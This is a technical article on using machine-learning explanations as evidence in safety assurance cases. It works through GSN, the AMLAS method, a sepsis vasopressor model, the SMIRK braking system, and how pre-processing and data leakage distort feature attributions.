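# Using explanations as evidence in assurance cases for machine-learning components

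## Assurance cases, learned components and explanations

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context of use. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. Standards and regulations in nuclear energy, air-traffic control and medical devices call for safety cases, and developers now have to write them for systems that contain machine learning. This is difficult because developers fit the behaviour of the learned component to data instead of writing it by hand, and often nobody can tell from examining the component why it does what it does. Researchers have built many methods that produce explanations, which are descriptions of why a model gives its outputs, and some safety engineers propose using them as evidence in the assurance case.

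### The parts of an assurance case

The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact containing a convincing and sound argument for a claim, based on tangible evidence and made under a given context. Here, as in logic, an argument is sound if its premises are all true and its conclusion follows from them. The claim is a statement that can be true or false, for example that a memory board fails less than once in a thousand years of operation. The context defines the claim's terms and the conditions under which it holds. Evidence may be a test report, a design description or an operational record, and each item should come with its scope, uncertainty and underlying assumptions. A strategy is the reasoning that leads from smaller claims to a larger one.

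Few real assurance cases reach certainty. ISO/IEC/IEEE list the inference from one claim to another, the relevance of the context, and the trustworthiness of the evidence as sources of doubt. An explanation offered as evidence is open to doubt on all of these grounds. It may misdescribe the model, describe the model's behaviour on patients unlike those it will be used for, or be accurate but irrelevant to the requirement.

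Engineers usually draw the argument. The most common notation is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s and whose current definition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), SCSC being the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of practitioners. A small example needs only three boxes. Take a self-driving car with a learned component that looks for stop signs in camera images:

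- A rectangle, the shape for a claim (a "goal" in GSN), contains the words "The detector finds stop signs with the required precision".
- A box with rounded ends, to its side, holds the context: "UK roads, within the listed ranges of rain, fog and glare".
- A circle underneath holds the evidence (a "solution"): "Results of tests on the verification data".

An arrow with a solid head runs from the rectangle to the circle and means "supported by". An arrow with a hollow head runs from the rectangle to the context and means "in context of". The circle contains no claim, only a reference to a document. In larger arguments, rectangles support other rectangles, and a parallelogram between them holds the strategy, such as arguing over each identified hazard in turn. Ovals hold justifications and assumptions, and the author leaves the assumptions unsupported on purpose. The arrows represent the author's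 assertion that the lower boxes are enough to establish the upper one. That assertion may be wrong, and SCSC warn that using the notation does not make an argument true. The notation does let a reviewer see clearly which step to dispute.

### Verification and validation

Medical-device regulators divide the checking of a product into verification and validation. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators agree on common terms, defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a product fulfils its specified requirements. It defines validation as the same kind of confirmation that the product fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) adopts both definitions and adds the old engineering gloss that verification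 concerns building the system right and validation concerns building the right system. For the stop-sign detector, verification means showing that it reaches the required precision, and validation means showing that this precision lets the car stop in time on real roads. If the required precision is set too low, the detector can pass verification and the car will still run stop signs.

Machine-learning developers use "validation" in a different sense, to mean tuning a model while they are still building it. The US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to avoid that usage in their submissions in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). A "validation accuracy" from the tuning data is poor evidence that a model meets any requirement, because the developers picked the model that did well on those data. The IMDRF, in its draft *Technical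 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), recommends validation data that are independent of development and representative of the people on whom clinicians will use the device.

### Why a learned component strains the usual approach

Engineers develop conventional software from requirements through design to code, and in critical systems they trace each safety requirement through every step. If an alarm must sound above a certain pressure, a reviewer can find the lines of code that compare the pressure with the limit. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with machine learning, where developers train a model on data, measure its performance, make adjustments, and repeat until its performance is satisfactory.

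In supervised learning (the kind that most assurance work addresses), developers collect *n* pairs of an input and its correct output, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ). They assume that some unknown function *f* produced the outputs, and they adjust the parameters of a model *h* until it approximates *f* on the examples. They want *h* to do well on inputs that were not among the examples. For the stop-sign detector, a single high-definition video frame contains more than six million numbers, so no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The detector's behaviour is spread over its parameters, with no line of code that corresponds to "find stop signs", and the patterns it has learned need not match anything a person would look for. McDermid and colleagues give the example of image classifiers that misclassify images when somebody adds noise too faint for a human to see.

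Specifying what the component should do is a separate problem. If developers could fully describe what a stop sign looks like in rain, at dusk or half behind a branch, they could code that description and would have little reason to use machine learning. Because they can't, they supply representative data in place of a detailed specification. In medicine, they often measure the model against human experts, but Jia and colleagues observe that clinicians differ from one another, vary over time and may disagree about the best treatment, so expert judgement is not a fixed standard.

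Some requirements remain, mostly statistical ones such as a minimum precision on a given kind of data, and tests can provide evidence that a model meets them. But a model can pass the tests by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the collected data but not reliably in use, and nobody can detect this from the score alone. The FDA makes a related point about medical models, which rely on correlations that may not match any plausible biological mechanism. Jia and colleagues see a role for explanations here, because a clinician can look at one and judge whether the predictions rest on valid clinical factors, even when nobody has stated the requirements in full. After trying this on a model that helps decide when a patient can come off a ventilator, they conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but insufficient on their own to assure safety.

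### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is the original guidance. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is a later account that uses the stop-sign detector as its worked example; the detector is not a deployed product. The method has six stages. Each ends with an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks that engineers fill in for their own system. Engineers often return to an earlier stage because of results from a later one.

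In the first stage, scoping, engineers start with the hazards of the whole vehicle and assign safety requirements to the component, without yet mentioning machine learning. For example, the detector must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when one lies within 80 metres on the planned path. The probability that it reports a sign that is not there must be below 1% per frame, and it must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Engineers derive such figures from how many signs a careful human driver would miss per thousand miles, how many signs the car will meet, and how many frames the camera delivers before the car has to brake.

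**Stage 2, requirements.** The engineers translate these requirements into quantities they can measure on a model. Here the result is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obscuration and damage to the sign. Mean average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right, and how well its boxes overlap the real signs. Because an average may stay above 0.90 while one of the original requirements fails, Paterson and colleagues ask for a justification that the threshold satisfies all of them.

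In **stage 3**, the team prepares separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification. The data must be relevant to the place of use, accurate and balanced between classes, and must cover all the listed conditions. In the example, the images come from Germany, so somebody has to find and remove road signs that do not occur in Britain.

**Stage 4, learning.** Developers train candidate models, evaluate them on the internal test data and choose one. They record each decision and its reason in a development log.

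**Stage 5, verification.** People independent of the developers check the chosen model against the requirements from stage 2, using data not used in development. They deliberately include a disproportionate number of hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where they can, they add formal verification, a mathematical proof that a stated property holds. Such proofs typically show that small changes to a given input cannot change the output, but do not yet scale to the networks in many industrial applications.

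**Stage 6, deployment.** The engineers integrate the model into the vehicle, repeat tests on the vehicle's hardware (which may store the model's parameters at lower precision) and set up monitoring for conditions they did not assume.

Verification evidence enters at stage 5, in the circles beneath the claim that the model satisfies a given safety requirement. Besides the test results, the pattern requires support for the claims that the verification data are sufficient, that the test platform resembles the real one, and that the verifiers worked independently. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues present a forerunner of AMLAS and state the principle behind this: the evidence must show that the model meets the safety requirements, not only that it performs well.

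The stage 5 pattern has places for test results and formal proofs but not for explanations. Anyone who wants to use an explanation as verification evidence has to attach it beneath the same claim and argue separately that it is relevant to the requirement. AMLAS is also limited to supervised learning that ends before deployment, and it does not cover large language models.

### The families of explanation

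Sources define explainability and interpretability differently. IMDRF, following the American standards institute NIST, uses explainability for the mechanisms behind a system's operation and interpretability for the meaning of its output to the people who use it. Jia and colleagues treat interpretability as a necessary part of explainability. The methods are easier to tell apart than the terms. Suppose a property website uses a model to estimate the price of a house from its floor area, its age, its distance from a station and the photographs in the listing.

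An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because people can read the model itself. For example, a house-price model might add a fixed number of pounds for each square metre and subtract a fixed number for each year of age. This works less well when a model has hundreds of features. A surrogate model is a simple, readable model fitted to the outputs of a complex one, either across all houses or only for houses similar to the one in question. LIME, a widely used method, does the latter.

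Feature attributions give each feature a score for its contribution to an output. In an estimate of a property's price, for example, the floor area might add £40,000 and the distance from the station might subtract £15,000. SHAP, the best-known attribution method, treats the features as players in a cooperative game and divides the prediction among them. The formulas and the meaning of the scores differ between methods. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input for which the model gives a different output. For example, the estimate would have passed £300,000 if the floor area had been 90 square metres instead of 80.

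Influential training examples are those that most affected the model or a particular prediction. For a house valuation, they might be the sales of two neighbouring houses last spring. Concept-based explanations involve searching inside a neural network for ideas that people recognise, such as "renovated kitchen" in the photographs, and estimating how much the output depends on them.

A local explanation covers a single output, such as why one house got its price, while a global explanation covers the model as a whole, such as how age affects prices in general. The difference matters for assurance because a requirement normally covers the whole operating domain, the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. Most available methods are local. In a table of explanation methods, Jia and colleagues list fourteen that analysts apply to a finished model, and mark twelve of them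 as local. To support a claim about the whole model with local explanations, an engineer has to collect them for many cases and argue that those cases represent the rest.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the way the model produces its output. Plausibility is how right the explanation looks to a human expert, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the house-price model has learned to associate a luxury agency's logo in photographs with high prices. Most estate agents would accept an explanation that attributes the price to floor area and location, although it would be wrong about the model. They would find it absurd to attribute the price mainly to the logo, but that explanation would be faithful and far more useful to a safety engineer because it exposes the shortcut.

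An interpretable model serves as its own explanation, so the explanation's fidelity (the term Jia and colleagues use) is high by construction. Some researchers conclude that safety-critical tasks should use only models of this kind. Methods that explain a complex model after the fact give approximations, and McDermid and colleagues caution that presenting these as more rigorous or complete than they are will create unjustified trust. Expert review offers only partial protection, because experts judge whether an explanation is plausible, and checking whether it is faithful requires testing it against the model.

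## Requirements that an explanation can help to verify

Suppose a hospital plans to use a model that advises doctors on drug doses, and its safety team writes two requirements. A patient's ethnicity must not influence the advice, and doctors must receive a usable reason with it. Engineers can use explanations as evidence about whether the model meets the first requirement, and doctors don't need to see those explanations. The second requirement makes explanations part of the product, so the team also needs evidence that they reach the doctor in time, that the doctor understands them, and that they describe the model accurately.

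Evidence for one of these requirements seldom supports the other. Doctors may like a list of the five most important features, but the list does not show whether ethnicity, ranked thirtieth, changes the dose for some patients. A statistical analysis that answered that question might mean nothing to a doctor at the bedside.

### Explainability as a required property

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a GSN pattern whose top claim is that a given model is sufficiently interpretable in a given context. Engineers fill in the model, the sense of "interpretable" and the context, then support the claim by arguing for the right method, the right context and the right format. The method is right if it gives the type of explanation that the top claim calls for and is faithful enough to the model. The context covers time, setting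 and audience. For example, clinicians may need an explanation with every diagnosis, while investigators may need one from a self-driving car only after an incident. The format is right if the audience can understand it and finds it relevant.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a system from the AI company DeepMind that detects retinal disease. One neural network turns a scan of the eye into a map of its tissues. A second network uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels. Retinal clinicians also work from tissues to diagnosis, so they can follow the system's logic and look at the map alongside each diagnosis. Ward and Habli therefore argue that the explanation method is right. They also argue that it is faithful by definition, because the explanation is the structure of the system itself. The context for the explanation is the clinic at the time of diagnosis,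 and its format is the map.

The argument is sound, but it covers only the connection between the two networks. A clinician can compare the map with the scan and spot a wrongly labelled tissue, but cannot see why the second network turned a correct map into an urgent referral. The example's only evidence is the map and the system's structure. A stricter case would add a trial of whether clinicians who have the map catch more of the system's errors than those who don't.

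User studies may be unavoidable. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in explainable AI and certification. Almost all agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies. Some also criticised researchers for assuming that users always want a complete explanation, when physicians typically want one only in particular cases.

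Standards bodies have begun to specify explainability. ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, includes it among the safety-related properties, according to *Output Type Before Quality* by Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026). ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) considers the objectives of different stakeholders. The University of York's online guidance, *Interpretability requirements*, also distinguishes between stakeholders, stating that developers mostly need global explanations to improve a design, while end users need local ones to understand individual decisions.

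### Four forms of feature requirement

When an explanation serves as evidence for some other property, that property usually concerns how the model uses a feature. An engineer may require that a feature matters, that it does not matter, that it pushes the output in a known direction, or that it does not dominate. To be checkable, each requirement needs an acceptance criterion, a result that the team agrees in advance will count as a pass.

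A model might decide whether to recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Let *h*(*x*) be the strength of its recommendation for a patient with features *x*. The requirement that gender must not matter means that *h*(*x*) = *h*(*x*′) whenever *x* and *x*′ differ only in gender. The requirement on direction could be that *h*(*x*′) ≥ *h*(*x*) whenever *x*′ differs from *x* only in having lower blood pressure. For a feature to matter, changing it must change the output in enough cases to be clinically relevant. For feature *j* not to dominate, its share of the total importance, *I*ⱼ / (*I*₁ + … + *I*ₙ), must stay below a limit, where *I*ⱼ is the importance score of feature *j*.

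The thresholds in this table are illustrative.

| Requirement | Example | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Must matter | Shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) | It ranks among the ten most important of 48 features |
| Must not matter | Gender | A search finds no patient for whom changing gender alone changes the recommendation |
| Known direction | Low blood pressure favours a vasopressor | In explanations for 500 patients with low blood pressure, it never counts against the drug |
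| Must not dominate | A single score of organ failure | It has no more than 40% of the total importance |

A criterion should also specify the explanation method, the data and the model output, because changing any of them can change the result. The team should write the criterion down before anyone sees the explanations. People are good at justifying an unexpected ranking, so a criterion they write afterwards will tend to fit whatever the model does.

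### From hazard to requirement: treating sepsis

Sepsis is a dysregulated response to infection that damages the organs. *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021), a doctoral thesis at York, starts from a published model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. The model was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from rewards, here based largely on patient survival. Every four hours it chooses among 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. In the planned workflow, a doctor first proposes a dose, then sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision.

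Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers analysed this workflow with SHARD, a method in which analysts apply guidewords such as "omission", "incorrect" and "late" to each step to find what could go wrong. They identified six hazards in giving vasopressors, including omitting the drug, giving the wrong one and giving it late. Jia concentrated on a sudden change between two consecutive doses. A sharp drop in dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. The body clears norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within minutes, so a change in dose takes effect quickly.

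Working backwards through the workflow, the team found 19 possible causes of a sudden change. Some lay with equipment or staff, such as a kinked line or a nurse's miscalculation. Five lay in the design of the model, and from these the team derived its requirements. The main one, R0, was that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". Five more detailed requirements supported it:

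- R1: the model's features must be sufficient to control sudden changes.
- R2: the reward function must recognise the desired clinical outcome.
- R3: the cost function, which training minimises, must penalise hazardous behaviour.
- R4: the developers must optimise the training settings on separate validation data.
- R5: the patients in the data must meet recognised criteria for sepsis.

Jia then tested the model on the records of 2,160 patients. She counted a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses as hazardous, which roughly means jumping from no vasopressor to the highest level or back. Doctors had made such a change for 60 patients (3%), while the original model recommended one for 756 (35%). Jia added the change from the previous dose as a feature and put a penalty for large jumps in the cost function. After retraining, the number fell to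 170 (8%). Both models had a higher estimated reward than the doctors' 7.16, but the original scored 10.9 against the modified model's 8.07, so a team that chose by estimated reward alone would have picked the more hazardous model.

After these tests, Jia produced the explanation by training two surrogate models, one to imitate the modified model and one to imitate the doctors' recorded decisions. She then shuffled the values of each feature in turn and measured how much each surrogate's predictions worsened, a method known as permutation importance. The SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, ranked first for both surrogates, while gender and readmission ranked low. The modified model relied more on shock index and less on SOFA than the doctors' decisions did. Jia concluded that the model relied mainly on sensible clinical parameters and that no single factor dominated it.

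That conclusion covers three of the four forms of feature requirement: shock index should matter, gender should not, and SOFA should not dominate. It does not cover the fourth, direction, because permutation importance has no sign. R0 to R5 contain no rules of these kinds and set no limits for importance, so the ranking was a plausibility check with no pass criterion. The ranking also had little bearing on the hazard, because the surrogates predicted only whether the model would recommend any vasopressor. Jia deliberately left out the size of the dose, so a model could produce the same ranking and still jump between no drug and the maximum dose. In the safety case, Jia was right to use the ranking to support a separate claim about interpretability and the counts of dose changes to support R0.

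### Interpretability analysis as a pass/fail criterion

The automotive standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), allows for a pass mark. It deals with hazards that arise when every part works as built but the specification or performance is inadequate for the situation. A stop-sign detector that has learned a shortcut fits this description.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the standard's forerunner, already raises the problem of shortcuts. An annex on training warns of coincidental correlations and suggests testing the system on a separately collected and labelled database, with pass/fail criteria that the team selects before accepting the trained parameters. This test can reveal a shortcut only if the coincidence is absent from the new database. If every stop sign in both databases stands at a junction, a detector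 that responds to junctions will pass on both.

An explanation could expose such a detector. According to Fresz and colleagues, the 2022 standard recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that its decisions rest on relevant data and not on artefacts. Engineers can include this analysis as a pass/fail criterion in validation or verification. For the stop-sign detector, they might require at least 80% of the attribution to fall inside the sign's outline in at least 95% of test images. These figures are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own.

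The provision is advisory. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023), a presentation on the relevant standards, places the guidance on machine learning in Annex D.2. ISO (2022) labelled Annex D "informative", so manufacturers can conform to the standard without following the guidance. The provision still gives engineers a recognised precedent for including an explanation in the verification evidence, which the AMLAS pattern does not.

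### The argument in five premises

An engineer who offers an explanation as evidence wants to move from "the reviewers found no violation in the explanations" to "the hazard is under control". That step depends on five premises:

1. Meeting the requirement controls the hazard.
2. The explanation is of a kind that could reveal a violation. A ranking of features, as Priyadershi and colleagues point out, cannot show a chain of causes however well engineers compute it.
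3. The explanation is faithful to the model. Ward and Habli warn that even explanations with high measured fidelity can mislead users.
4. The cases that the engineers explained represent the operating domain.
5. The reviewers would notice a violation if an explanation showed one.

Premise 1 connects the requirement to the hazard, and premises 2 to 5 connect the explanations to the requirement. If the model violated the requirement somewhere in the operating domain, the explained cases would include the violation, the explanations would show it and the reviewers would see it. They saw no violation, so the model probably meets the requirement. The argument fails if any of the five premises is false, and strong support for one does not make up for weakness in another. For instance, perfectly faithful explanations of a few hundred daytime images are little use for a claim about driving at night.

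### Does meeting the requirement control the hazard?

Premise 1 is easy to overlook because it does not concern the quality of the explanation. Picardi and colleagues hold that requirements for a learned component must preserve the intent of the system's safety requirements, be complete with respect to them and to the operating conditions, and be unambiguous. One of their examples shows how that intent can be lost. Because pedestrians pushing bicycles had caused earlier system failures, the system must identify them. For the learned component, this becomes a requirement that the training data contain enough pictures of such pedestrians. A model can meet that requirement and still miss the pedestrians.

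The original sepsis model went wrong in the same way. Jia treated its design as satisfying R1 to R5 and noted that one could infer R0 from this, but she insisted on checking after training, which revealed the sudden changes in 35% of patients. Arguably, the model had never met R1 and R3, since its features and cost function turned out to be inadequate, but the team learned this only by measuring the doses. When requirements use words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate", a reviewer can approve a design in good faith and later reverse the verdict without any change to the model.

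R0 is open to interpretation. Jia judged that the modified model met it, with sudden changes in 8% of patients, compared with 3% under the doctors. Another reviewer could reasonably deny that this is "close to clinician practice". Setting a limit in advance, such as "no more than 4% of patients", would have removed the ambiguity. The comparison also assumes that the doctors' practice is safe, but Jia describes the best strategy for giving fluids and vasopressors as still unclear.

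A model can also satisfy a feature rule and still cause the harm that the rule was meant to prevent. For example, a requirement to ignore ethnicity is probably meant to stop some groups from receiving worse care. Developers can satisfy it by deleting ethnicity from the inputs, and every faithful explanation will then give ethnicity no weight. But the model may recover much of the same information from postcode or language. Ignoring ethnicity can even cause the harm. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, overestimate it more often in patients with dark skin, so a model that treats a given reading the same way for every patient will miss more cases of low oxygen among them.

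Experts also change their minds about which features should matter. For about two decades, the standard equations for estimating kidney function from a blood test gave Black patients a higher result than other patients with the same values. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney societies recommended an equation without race, partly out of concern that the higher results delayed specialist care. A reviewer today might therefore reject a model for using race, which a reviewer in 2010 might have required. In the sepsis study, the team did not apply the guideword "early" to vasopressors because clinicians were still investigating whether earlier treatment is better, so a safety requirement on that point would have been premature.

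The rule that SOFA must matter but not dominate also has problems. Clinicians calculate part of the SOFA score from the patient's current vasopressor dose, so a high rank for SOFA may partly reflect that the patient is already on the drug. A model could therefore pass the "must matter" test for a reason with little clinical value. The doctors' recorded decisions depended on SOFA more heavily than the modified model did, so the model might meet a strict limit on dominance that the doctors' decisions would exceed. That could mean that doctors rely too much on one score, or that the limit has no basis. The hazard analysis does not show which is true, because none of the six hazards concerns reliance on a single score.

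Even a well-chosen requirement on the model controls only part of a hazard. Fourteen of the 19 causes of a sudden dose change lay outside the model's design, in the pump, the staff or the model's input data. Jia therefore placed the model's requirements in a wider safety case, alongside controls such as the infusion pump's alarm and nurses taking concerns back to the doctor.

Premise 1 is most secure when engineers derive the feature rule from a named hazard, record the clinical evidence for it and pair it with a direct requirement on behaviour, such as a limit on dose changes. The feature rule is then more useful for rejecting models than for accepting them. If gender had ranked highest, the team would have had good reason to stop and investigate, regardless of the dose counts. Gender's low rank removed one cause for concern but did not address the sudden dose changes in 170 patients.

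## Preparing the data and selecting the features

An explanation describes a model in terms of its features, and developers decide what those features contain before they train the model. They choose whose records to include, convert units, fill in missing values, turn categories into numbers and discard some features. Any of these steps can move a feature up or down a later ranking, so a reviewer who wants to judge the ranking needs to know how the developers carried them out.

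### Writing down what the data must contain

AMLAS sorts data requirements into relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate poor balance with a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the data came from men, although hospitals would use the model for both sexes. Completeness is hard to achieve because the number of combinations grows quickly with each added condition. For example, 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations, and the engineers have to find the ones with no images and explain why the gaps are acceptable.

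SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK's learned component, including 20 data requirements. The table gives one requirement for each criterion.

| Criterion | Requirement | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images assume a camera position like the one on the car | Review of the simulator scripts and a sample of images |
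| Completeness | Pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 metres | Plot of the distances in the data |
| Accuracy | The box around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension | The simulator's own record of the pedestrian's position, and a sample of images |
| Balance | The mix of ages is fair | Comparison with Swedish population and accident figures |

A matrix links the data requirements to the requirements on the model, so an assessor can see which data support which claim. A log describes how the team generated the images. They came from 4,928 simulated scenes with a pedestrian and 100 with a simple shape, such as a cone, for which the car should not brake.

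Assessors could disagree about whether the data meet the balance requirement. People under 20 make up 23% of Sweden's population, 27% of its pedestrian accidents and 12% of the fatal ones. The team used fatal accidents as its main guide, and 12.5% of its pedestrians are children. Another assessor could reasonably ask for twice as many. Completeness is also relative to what the simulator offered, which was only eight human figures. Borg and colleagues warn that simulated data particularly limit the value of the negative examples, which include cones and pyramids but no statues or advertising boards.

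### How pre-processing changes an explanation

Developers should check units and ranges first. Hawkins and colleagues offer a sample requirement that the data include patients with bilirubin, a marker of liver function, across the range 5.13 to 32.49, without giving the unit. This range runs from normal to mildly raised in micromoles per litre, which British hospitals use, but in milligrams per decilitre, the American unit, even the lowest value would mean obvious jaundice. If two hospitals send unconverted records in different units, the bilirubin value also indicates which hospital treated the patient. A model may use that information, and a reviewer who sees bilirubin near the top of the feature ranking will find it medically sensible. Plotting the range for each hospital would expose the error, and the plots are worth keeping as evidence.

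Missing values cause subtler problems. Developers usually fill the gaps with estimates (imputation), but in hospital records a gap is often informative because doctors order tests when they are worried. *Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) examines a commercial model that warns of death, cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer to intensive care. Among 6,039 hospital stays, the lactate test was missing in over 80% of those without such an event and in 7% of those with one. If a patient has no earlier result, the model fills the gap with a normal value, so "normal lactate" can mean either that the result was normal or that no doctor saw a reason to order the test.

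To isolate this effect, Sim and colleagues trained one model on vital signs and age, and another that also received a yes/no flag for whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, without the results. Adding the flag raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.831 to 0.849. This area is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who deteriorates than to one who does not. When an explanation attributes a prediction to lactate, that attribution may therefore partly reflect the suspicion that led the doctor to order the test.

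A model that relies on such gaps works only while doctors keep the same habits. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated 20,000 patients in whom a missing measurement indicated low risk. A model that used this signal scored 0.699 on the same measure. When measurements went missing at random, it scored 0.541, barely better than guessing. Developers can make the reliance visible by giving the model a separate "not measured" feature, which gets its own score in an explanation.

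Imputation also shifts importance by simple arithmetic. In a linear model, the SHAP value of a feature for one patient is

φ = *β*(*x* − *x̄*),

where *β* is the feature's weight, *x* the patient's value and *x̄* the average. If developers fill a gap with the average, then *x* = *x̄* and φ = 0, so the more gaps there are among the explained patients, the less important the feature tends to look. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, proved this for a model with one feature and then deleted 20% of the values from data on Californian house prices. In a linear model of the complete data, latitude was the most important feature. After each of six kinds of imputation, median income came first. Choosing the imputation method by predictive accuracy does not solve the problem, because the method with the most accurate predictions was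 not the one that best preserved the SHAP values.

Estimating missing values from other features can blur what a feature means. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of estimating missing blood pressures from the patient's age. For those patients, "blood pressure" is just age on a different scale, so any importance that an explanation gives it reflects age rather than measured blood pressure.

The way developers encode a feature as numbers can also change how important it appears in an explanation. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a trained model fixed and changed only the representation of age. For one person in American census data, replacing exact ages with 12 age bands moved age from the most important feature to the fifth, although the model's prediction stayed the same. By merging racial categories, they could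 reduce the importance of race to almost nothing. A developer could therefore deliberately choose a grouping that makes a forbidden feature seem harmless.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 120 people that accounted for the slight random variation between runs in SHAP values as usually computed. Grouping ages changed the SHAP value of age by more than this variation in all six settings, but hardly changed the ranking of features. When age had ranked first, Hwang and colleagues often saw it fall three to five places. The studies used different models and data, so a team has to measure the effect on its own model. It should also specify the encoding in the acceptance criterion. If the encoding splits one categorical feature into many yes/no columns, such as 15 for occupation, a limit on dominance should apply to their combined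 score.

Scaling affects methods that report slopes, such as LIME. Suppose a risk score changes by 0.04 for each degree of body temperature and by 0.003 for each millimetre of mercury of blood pressure. If temperature typically varies between patients by 0.7 degrees and blood pressure by 20 millimetres, a typical difference in blood pressure changes the score by 0.06 and one in temperature by only 0.028, even though temperature has the larger slope. SHAP values for a linear model avoid this problem, because changing the unit of *x* changes *β* by the inverse factor.

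### Splitting by patient, site or time

Developers then divide the data into sets for training and testing. A patient in intensive care may contribute a row of data every four hours, and if developers assign rows at random, the same patient will appear in both sets. The model can then use height and weight to match test rows to patients in the training set. Its test score will be too high, and so will the importance of height and weight in any explanation computed on the test set. Assigning all of a patient's rows to the same set prevents this. Developers can also hold back all the data from one hospital to test whether the model relies on local practices, or the most recent year of data to test whether it still performs well after practice changes.

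The SMIRK team kept all frames of a video in the same set, and also kept each pedestrian figure in a single set. The developers trained on three adult figures and tested on two others, while the independent verifiers used a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Separating the figures revealed a weakness in a second network, which rejects images unlike the training data so that the car does not brake for cones. Within 80 metres, this network increased the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 173 to 193 on the internal test data, but from 210 to 2,972 on the verification data. The component still detected pedestrians in 94% of the images, just above the required 93%. A random split would probably have hidden how small this margin was.

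### Methods of selecting features

*Decoding Radiomics*, a guide to machine learning on medical images, divides feature selection methods into filter, wrapper and embedded methods. A filter method scores each feature against the outcome without training the model, for example by its correlation with vasopressor use, and discards features that score below a threshold. It is fast, but it scores features one at a time, so it can discard two that are informative only together.

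A wrapper method trains the model repeatedly on different sets of features and compares the results. In recursive feature elimination, for example, developers train on all 48 features of the sepsis data, remove the least useful one, retrain, and continue until performance suffers. An embedded method selects features during training. The best known is the lasso, which fits a linear model by minimising

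prediction error + *λ*(|*β*₁| + … + |*β*ₚ|),

where *β*₁ to *β*ₚ are the weights of the *p* features. The penalty makes the weights of weak features exactly zero, and a larger *λ* removes more of them.

Developers can also select features by permutation importance, the shuffling method Jia used to compare the sepsis model with doctors' decisions. They should not discard all the low-scoring features at once. If the data contain both systolic and mean blood pressure, a model can partly make up for the shuffling of one by using the other, so both may score close to zero. Discarding both would leave the model without any measure of blood pressure.

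### Leakage from selecting too early

Developers have to split the data before they select features. If they select on all the data, information about the test patients leaks into the model. For example, if 10,000 features unrelated to the outcome are measured in 100 patients, more than 400 of the features will by chance have a correlation with it stronger than 0.2 in either direction. Because the test patients helped to produce those correlations, the chosen features will seem to predict those patients' outcomes too.

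Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, used brain scans of several hundred young people to predict age, reasoning ability and attention problems, keeping the 5% of brain connections that seemed most useful. When they selected the connections correctly, using only the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems was 0.01, so the model had learned nothing. When they selected the connections using all the data, the correlation rose to 0.48. The increase was smaller for the measures that the model could already predict without leakage. The correlation rose by 0.17 from 0.30 for reasoning ability, and by 0.03 from 0.80 for age. Duplicating 20% of the participants, so that copies could appear in both the training and test data, raised the correlation for attention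 problems by 0.28.

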